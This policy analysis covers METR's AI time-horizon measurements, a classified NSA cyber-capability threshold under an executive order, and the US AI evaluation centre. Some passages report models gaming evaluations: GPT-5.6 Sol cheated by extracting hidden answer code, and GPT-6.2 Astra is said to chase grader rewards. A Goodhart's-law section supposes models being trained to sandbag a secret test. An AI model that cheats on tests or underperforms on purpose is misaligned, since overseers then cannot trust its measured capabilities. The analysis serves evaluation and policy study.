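These dates illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. They assume that the pace stays constant and that Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours. With a four-month doubling time, starting from the bottom of the horizon's confidence interval moves the date to October 2027, and starting from the top moves it to July 2026, which has already passed.

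METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, a horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every four months would reach that length in early September, the month GPT-6 Astra came out. This agreement only weakly confirms the trend, because METR used a different set of tasks and estimated most of the human times.

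### Too few hard tasks

In 2026 METR ran short of tasks that the best models failed, as AISI did in its cyber tests. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the limit of the model's ability. METR researcher David Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

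Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder points out. If all five took exactly 16 hours, the curve used above for Mythos Preview would give a model with a 16-hour horizon a 50 percent chance of completing each task, and a model with a 64-hour horizon an 80 percent chance. The stronger model would complete four of the five on average, but the weaker one would complete at least four about 19 percent of the time. Running each task six times helps less than it seems to, because a model often gets the same result on every attempt.

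METR also had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

METR has written longer tasks to address this, but they take longer to time. A single attempt at a 167-hour task would occupy a professional for a month. In its September pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) relied on just five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model faster on a limited budget. A few difficult tasks can show whether a model has some important ability, but they can't place the model precisely on a trend.

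### Three ways to count cheating

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

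| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting the attempts as failures may underrate the model, which might have solved some tasks legitimately if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks METR most needed. METR considered none of the three figures robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time.

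METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a sensible way to reach a decision when the main test had failed, but because METR relied on the trend, its judgement cannot also be used as evidence for the trend.

Which figure matters depends on the planner's purpose. An officer buying software would want the 11.3-hour figure, because a program that passes its tests by stealing the answers is useless. An analyst worried about cyberattacks might see the cheating as a warning, because attackers also find and exploit bugs. Neither could assume that another model would cheat at the same rate, or even that Sol would under other instructions, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks influences how often models cheat. Newer models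 may well have the same problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an automated grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted.

### One model, two scores

The software around a model can change its score as much as the scoring rule can. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software the foundation uses for every developer's models, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

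ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. For a threat assessment, Astra's higher score of 99.9 percent is more relevant, because an adversary would use whatever software worked best. A planner who compared that score with an earlier model's score on the standard software would mistake some of the software's effect for progress in the model.

METR's own results depend less on the set-up. METR changed its testing software in January and ran five models on the old tasks with both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. On the new suite, each of the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizon with both versions. These differences are small compared with the effect of counting Sol's cheating differently. But all five models came out before 2026, and newer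 models' results may depend more on the software.

### Should planners extend the trend?

The best argument for extrapolating the trend is that it has held since 2019, as the horizon grew from seconds to hours. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. It also found exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. Epoch AI reports a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability from 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models.

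People who expected slower progress have sometimes had to revise their forecasts quickly. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made predictions for 2026 in mid-January. Within about a month, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software engineering predictions already seemed "much too conservative".

Errors in the human timings also affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is half as long, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic timing error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled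 people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Progress could also outpace the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Employees using the company's best internal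 model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but their estimate is a poor guide to the pace of the whole company's progress, which had only about doubled.

Critics of extrapolation object first to the choice of tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a computer scores all of METR's tasks, and that most lack common features of real jobs, such as working with others, sharing scarce resources and living with the consequences of mistakes. He also considers the sample of human testers far too small and unrepresentative. The reanalysis partly answers his complaint about the sample, at least for the doubling time, but not the one about the tasks. Developers can train a model by trial and error on work that a computer can check, so progress on such work may be unusually fast.

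METR's November update gives that view some support. It included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast the models will keep improving.

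Data from real research projects are harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents still failed on most tasks of four to eight hours, although models had passed a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite in February. Success also varied by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

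Models do even worse when they must succeed reliably. Naam calculates that they reach 80 percent success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert might need as little as a tenth of the time. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of at least threefold.

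OpenAI's percentages suggest that both sides are partly right. Fitting METR's type of curve to the midpoints of the two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the tasks in either range. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. But if the result is roughly right, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete half the time is growing almost as fast as METR's trend would suggest, while their reliability on short tasks is not improving much.

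### Planning with a pace but no date

Planners can safely conclude that models are completing much longer software tasks than they did a year ago, and that the time horizon has been doubling every few months. That is enough to justify reviewing plans several times a year and doubting any plan that assumes next year's models will be about as capable as this year's.

Uncertainty about the pace matters less over short periods. Over six months, a doubling time of 196 days gives 1.9-fold growth and one of 89 days gives 4.1-fold. Over three years, they give about 48-fold and 5,000-fold growth. Planners can allow for both possibilities when preparing for next spring, but they cannot get a useful estimate from the trend when choosing equipment for 2029. Planners also cannot tell from the data when growth will slow, because the early part of a curve that later levels off looks exponential.

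Predicting a date for AGI would require still more assumptions. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to reading the original study as confirmation that AGI was five years away, and the longer horizons since then do not answer that objection. A model that completes month-long programming tasks half the time could transform software work and still be unfit to run a military headquarters.

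An official who wants to use a time horizon as a trigger would need to decide in advance which tasks, success rate and agent software to use, and how to score cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have passed a trigger of 167 hours under one scoring rule and fallen far short of it under another.

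## Executive Order 14409: a classified threshold for cyber capability

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set a threshold for AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence and cyber agency, decides what counts as reaching it. Both the test and the threshold are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the NSA has avoided the problems METR had with its time horizons.

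### What section 3 provides

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is dated 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

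The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. The phrase could refer to the threshold or to the decision about a particular model, and commentators generally assume the Director controls both. NIST, the civilian standards agency, consults on building the system, but the order does not list it among those the Director consults on the determination.

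The rest of the system is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The public release may come some time after the limited release to partners.

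Section 3 also says that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. But Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), points out that a developer who declines to join the programme can still have its model labelled. If a developer declined, the NSA would probably have to wait for the model's release to test it, and a label would be much less useful by then.

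### From Mythos to the June order

The order grew out of concern over Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's simulated company network. Anthropic withheld it from the public in April and gave about 150 cyber defence organisations early access to repair their software. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber alarmed an administration that had previously cut CISA's funding and staff.

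A draft order from May asked developers to share their models at least 90 days before public release. Intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed at the time over who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

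The version Trump signed in June shortened the period from 90 days to 30. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, found the text otherwise almost the same as the leaked draft. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

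### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed the final text to a larger group of companies the next day, but Axios reports that they did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Public knowledge of its contents comes from people who were briefed.

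*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, and that neither quality is clearly defined. In September, one source described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean", which is far from a measured threshold. Officials may not have told the companies what the threshold is, or it may matter less in practice than the order suggests.

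Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more reliable, because a model's abilities can change between versions. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan also reads the framework as limiting model access for the developer's own employees, though the reported wording is vague.

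The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). On the day companies learned of this, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have covered Chinese developers anyway. But open models have trailed closed ones by only a few months, so a capability that the NSA finds in a covered model may soon appear in an open model that the agency has no arrangement to review before release.

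The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what remained unknown. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) cautions that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that companies had submitted anything. As of early December, no company or agency appears to have announced that a model had met the threshold or gone through the review.

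### How voluntary is it?

Other government actions have made the scheme look less voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the controls forced the models out of public use. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

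On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about 12 days. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, reached much the same conclusion in June.

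These cases show that developers have reason to fear refusing a request, but not that the classified threshold works or that anyone even used it, because officials had until August to produce it. A company might also prefer a known threshold to sudden export controls. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark is a sound basis for a mandatory system and that the order should have created one.

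### OpenAI's public threshold

OpenAI has its own threshold for cyber risk. On 1 September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the highest level, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

| | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's "Critical" level |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Director of the NSA | OpenAI |
| Definition | Classified | Public: a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route to severe harm |
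| Evidence | A classified benchmark | OpenAI's own assessment, using threat models that no third party validates |
| Known use | None announced | GPT-6 Astra |
| Effect | The developer can offer the government early access | Stricter safeguards |

Neither threshold automatically stops a release. OpenAI released Astra the same month, with refusals and monitoring to limit misuse.

OpenAI's definition is public, so outsiders can compare its label with other evidence. Irregular's and AISI's findings about Astra's cyber skills support a high rating, but they cannot settle whether Astra falls just above or just below the threshold, because "meaningful risk" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the rating. The NSA has no model to sell, but nobody outside the government can check its decisions against other evidence.

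### False alarms and misses

Even a good test can produce many false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose developers finish 20 models, two of them dangerous, and a test is right 90 percent of the time for both dangerous and harmless models. On average it flags 1.8 dangerous models (2 × 0.9) and 1.8 harmless ones (18 × 0.1), so half of the flags are false. If its errors are independent, there is also a 19 percent chance that the test misses at least one dangerous model.

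The proportion of flags that are false depends on how common dangerous models are. If ten of the 20 were dangerous, the same test would flag nine dangerous models and one harmless one. This may be closer to the current situation in cyber, since developers have regularly released models with abilities similar to Mythos's. False alarms would then be a smaller problem, but a label that applied to half of all new models would do little to help decide which to examine first.

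Most tests produce a score, and officials have to choose the cut-off above which a model counts as dangerous. A lower cut-off catches more of the dangerous models but delays more of the harmless ones. Suppose a high cut-off catches 60 percent of dangerous models and flags 2 percent of harmless ones, a middle one catches 90 percent and flags 10 percent, and a low one catches 99 percent and flags 40 percent. If each unnecessary review costs $50 million, the expected costs for the original 20 models are as follows.

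| Cut-off | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models delayed | Total if a miss costs $100 million | Total if a miss costs $1 billion | Total if a miss costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.8 | 0.36 | $98 million | $818 million | $4,018 million |
| Middle | 0.2 | 1.8 | $110 million | $290 million | $1,090 million |
| Low | 0.02 | 7.2 | $362 million | $380 million | $460 million |

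With these invented figures, the high cut-off is cheapest if a miss costs $100 million, the middle one if it costs $1 billion and the low one if it costs $5 billion. The middle cut-off is cheapest when a miss costs between 2.4 and 30 times as much as an unnecessary delay. Officials who choose a real cut-off are also judging this ratio, even if they don't write it down.

The harm attributed to a miss should include only what a review would have prevented. Under the order, the government cannot block a model that worries it. It can warn defenders and help them repair their software, which might prevent some attacks but not all. A review that can prevent little harm justifies less delay than the size of the worst possible attack would suggest.

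How much the review delays a release depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If the developer needs a month to prepare the release anyway, the review may add almost no delay, which is the basis of Sacks's optimism. But officials want models that are nearly ready for release, so some of the 30 days may delay the release. The review could also slow the company's own research if employees cannot use the model in the meantime. That would make Trump's worry about the lead over China more serious, because delaying a release does not by itself slow work on the next model.

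Shortening the review from 90 days to 30 also affects where the cut-off should be. Suppose a miss costs $2 billion and the cost of delay is proportional to its length, with a 90-day review costing $150 million and a 30-day review $50 million. A miss then costs about 13 times as much as the longer delay and 40 times as much as the shorter one, so the middle cut-off is best for a 90-day review and the low cut-off for a 30-day review. This assumes that the shorter review prevents as much harm, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify potential risks.

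No cut-off will catch models outside the scheme. If one of the two dangerous models is open-weight, the test with 90 percent accuracy misses an average of 1.1 dangerous models instead of 0.2, and even a perfect test would miss one.

### Goodhart's law

A threshold can also change the behaviour of the people it affects. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. A cyber benchmark may indicate danger well while nobody has much to gain from a particular score. Once a high score triggers a government review, a developer has a reason to lower the score without making the model safer.

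A developer could do this by training the model to perform badly on the kinds of task the developer expects in the test, or by submitting the model without its best tools. The developer could also release the model's weights, which would take the model outside the framework and might make it more dangerous. No public evidence shows that a developer has done any of these things in response to the order.

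The same thing can happen without intention to deceive if a developer trains a model to avoid one known failure and leaves related ones in place. That may be why Astra stayed within its limits in OpenAI's test but not in AISI's.

Some developers may want a high score. Nolan reports fears among open-source developers that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". If customers saw the "covered" label as proof of quality, companies might train for the test to earn it. An agency may also be tempted to set the cut-off low if it wants access to every model, or high if it is under pressure to avoid delays.

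Keeping the test secret makes it harder to train for. However, the order lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, and each answer reveals something about the threshold. In the simplest case, a developer that could produce versions with any score from 0 to 100 could narrow the threshold to a range of about three points with five questions, halving the range each time. A real developer would not know its scores on a hidden test, so it would learn much less. The NSA could make the threshold even harder to find by limiting the number of questions, changing the tasks regularly, and considering experts' judgement and the records of each run as well as the score.

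### What needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks and the threshold secret. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data. The best tasks may also use real flaws that the NSA knows about and software companies have not yet fixed, so publishing them would help attackers. From a precise threshold, an adversary could learn which abilities the NSA fears most, or which it believes it can defend against.

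But outsiders cannot check a classified test for mistakes. METR published its data, so an independent analyst could test how errors in its human timings affected its trend. AISI disclosed the router fault in its hardest range, so readers could allow for it. If the NSA's test had a similar fault, the developers whose models it affected might never find out. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* adds that most employees of AI companies lack security clearances, and these are some of the people best able to find a fault. A classified store of tests and model details could also become a target for foreign spies, a risk the Congressional Research Service raises.

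Critics with different political views object to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argues that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, expects the closed process to be arbitrary and burdensome. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that allied governments do not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

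The case for secrecy is strong for the tasks and reasonable for the exact threshold, but weak for the framework. Knowing which officials conduct a review, or how they choose trusted partners, would not help anyone attack a network. The order does not classify the framework. When asked why the framework was still private, a White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

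Secrecy about partners also gives people reason to suspect favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened. Published criteria would make such a choice much harder to hide.

Scale AI published a good deal about its DualChem chemistry benchmark without revealing the tasks. The NSA could similarly publish a general definition of the capability it tests for, its estimated rates of false alarms and misses, and the number of models it has found to be covered.

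### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the NSA is also experimenting with Mythos itself, to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This experience should help the agency judge how dangerous a model is, but the agency can also benefit from the early access that its own decisions encourage.

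The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are non-profit bodies that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what the partners do.

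This would be an improvement, because specialists outside the NSA could look for faults without making the tests public. But the centres already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of the developers but less independent of the agency whose work they were checking. Assessors who also reported to Congress would be freer to criticise the NSA.

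Representative Lori Trahan would go further and put oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led federal system, and was reworking it in November. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of how attacks work. The existing civilian testing centre has become a "bit player", according to *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026).

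A separate agreement between the White House and six AI companies does provide for some outside checking. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. These auditors will monitor the safety of the companies' models, but CNA mentions no role for them in checking the NSA's test.

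Industry worries mainly that any of these additions would cause delay. Cairncross argues that traditional regulations would be out of date within 48 hours of adoption. He exaggerates, but models are improving so quickly that officials will have to revise a fixed test often. That is a good reason to keep the details out of legislation, but not to exclude assessors from the process. The Federation accepts that its proposal would take extra time and money, and considers both manageable because the research centres already have the staff and facilities. Assessors could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark between releases, on models that are already public, so that each new model would need only the NSA's own review.

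## The US evaluation centre: access, staff, independence and safe testing

The United States already has a civilian body that tests frontier models, although the June order gave the classified cyber benchmark to the NSA. The Biden administration founded it within NIST in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

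The centre's work changed less than its name. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But the centre stayed within NIST and kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks through voluntary agreements with developers. It also gained the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. This is in tension with its testing role, because the same office now measures the risks of American products and defends them abroad.

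### How the centre gets models and experts

In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it renegotiated to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. The five agreements cover joint research and testing before and after a model's release. They gave the centre much of what a security evaluator needs, including access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the May announcement.

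The centre has no power to demand any of this. A developer could hand over a model late, leave out its best tools or end the agreement, and the centre could only object. Private evaluators are in a similar position. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asks what role government testing plays if companies also hire outside evaluators. One answer is that the government can test a model using secret information that no private firm may see.

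Lutnick's 2025 statement gave the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations, but NIST says the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. Some evaluations require this. For example, testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon involves writing questions and marking answers using classified knowledge.

Few people at a standards agency have that knowledge, so the centre gets it from other agencies through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's founding members in November 2024 as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They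 develop tests together and run joint exercises in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. Their work covers subjects from radiological security to conventional military capabilities.

The arrangement means the centre does not have to hire a specialist in every kind of weapon, but it also makes the centre depend on agencies with their own priorities. The NSA, for instance, now has its own benchmark and Super Intelligence Security Center. If it sent its best people there, the taskforce could lose much of its expertise even if its membership stayed the same.

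### Money and leadership

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts this at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies that UK AISI has roughly $80 million. Assuming for illustration that an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers or contractors.

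Staff time probably accounts for most of the cost of a good evaluation. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, but a typical run on it cost only a few hundred dollars. Reading the record of a run also takes time. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake made along the way. A centre short of staff will be tempted to check only the final result.

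The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he started. Some officials believed the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Someone who takes charge of testing a recent employer's models has a conflict of interest, but an agency can handle that by keeping the person out of those tests. Many of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a government that rules out former employees will have few candidates.

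Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to an official, his appointment had been interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It still had not done so in November, according to the Associated Press. Tests can continue under an acting head, but one who also runs NIST has limited time to negotiate with developers or argue with the White House.

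### The halt in publication

Soon after Trump signed the June order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. They also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements. The Journal's sources said the centre was still testing models internally. They also said some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had told a new group to do work that the centre was already doing.

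The White House finished the order's framework in August, and members of Congress began asking about the halt in publishing that month. The Associated Press found in November that the centre still wasn't publishing its research, so the original reason for the halt no longer explains it very well.

The halt had at least two exceptions, both for Chinese models. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3 must have come out after the instruction, because the developers did not release the models until 16 June and 16 July. If officials allow reports about rivals' models but hold back similar reports about American ones, the public will get a skewed picture even if every published figure is correct.

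The risk of helping attackers justifies leaving out details or delaying a report until companies have fixed their software, but it is a weak argument for publishing nothing. The Associated Press compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The AI centre has never had the power to set binding standards, so publication was one of its few ways to influence developers.

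The centre still publishes guidance and helps to build benchmarks such as DualChem. In October it issued practices for handling incidents during AI tests. This work helps others run better tests, but officials will learn little from it about how dangerous a particular model is.

### Closer to the White House

In November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The AP relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

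Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice also objects that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. Others think that officials close to the president will have more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since even good tests have little effect if nobody in authority reads the results. The Journal noted that the section on AI threats in the June national security memorandum named security officials but not the centre.

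The evidence up to November favours the critics. The White House had removed a director and stopped the centre's public assessments before the reported change, and the centre had received no extra money. But the new arrangement was only weeks old, and none of this shows that anyone changed a finding. If the optimists are right, the centre should soon have a larger budget, a permanent director and a regular role in decisions about models. The critics' case would become much stronger if the centre published only favourable results about American models.

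A testing body can be candid even when it is part of the government. UK AISI belongs to a ministry that promotes the technology industry, yet it publishes unwelcome results about leading American models and describes faults in its own tests. The centre's right to publish, its funding and its director's job security may matter more than whom the director reports to.

Developers have mostly supported the centre. OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised its testing. Their support is evidence that the staff are competent, but it is weaker evidence that the centre is independent, because a company may well prefer a competent tester that cannot regulate it.

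### What H.R. 9363 would change

A law could make the centre harder to weaken or abolish. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish such a centre, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, but it did not become law. On 18 June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a new bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), with sponsors from both parties. A week later the committee voted 29 to 0 to send it to the full House.

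The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the centre in NIST and name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the abbreviation CAISI. The centre would test American and foreign models, and developers could volunteer for classified or unclassified evaluations. It would have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified. The committee added a duty to assess trends in AI that does AI research on its own.

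The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The bill evidently does not treat a close tie to the White House as a threat in itself, but it would make the tie public and permanent, and the centre would also report to Congress every year.

The bill's protections are limited. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months, but the director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so the White House could repeat what it did in April. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. Information supplied by a developer would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to release it, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

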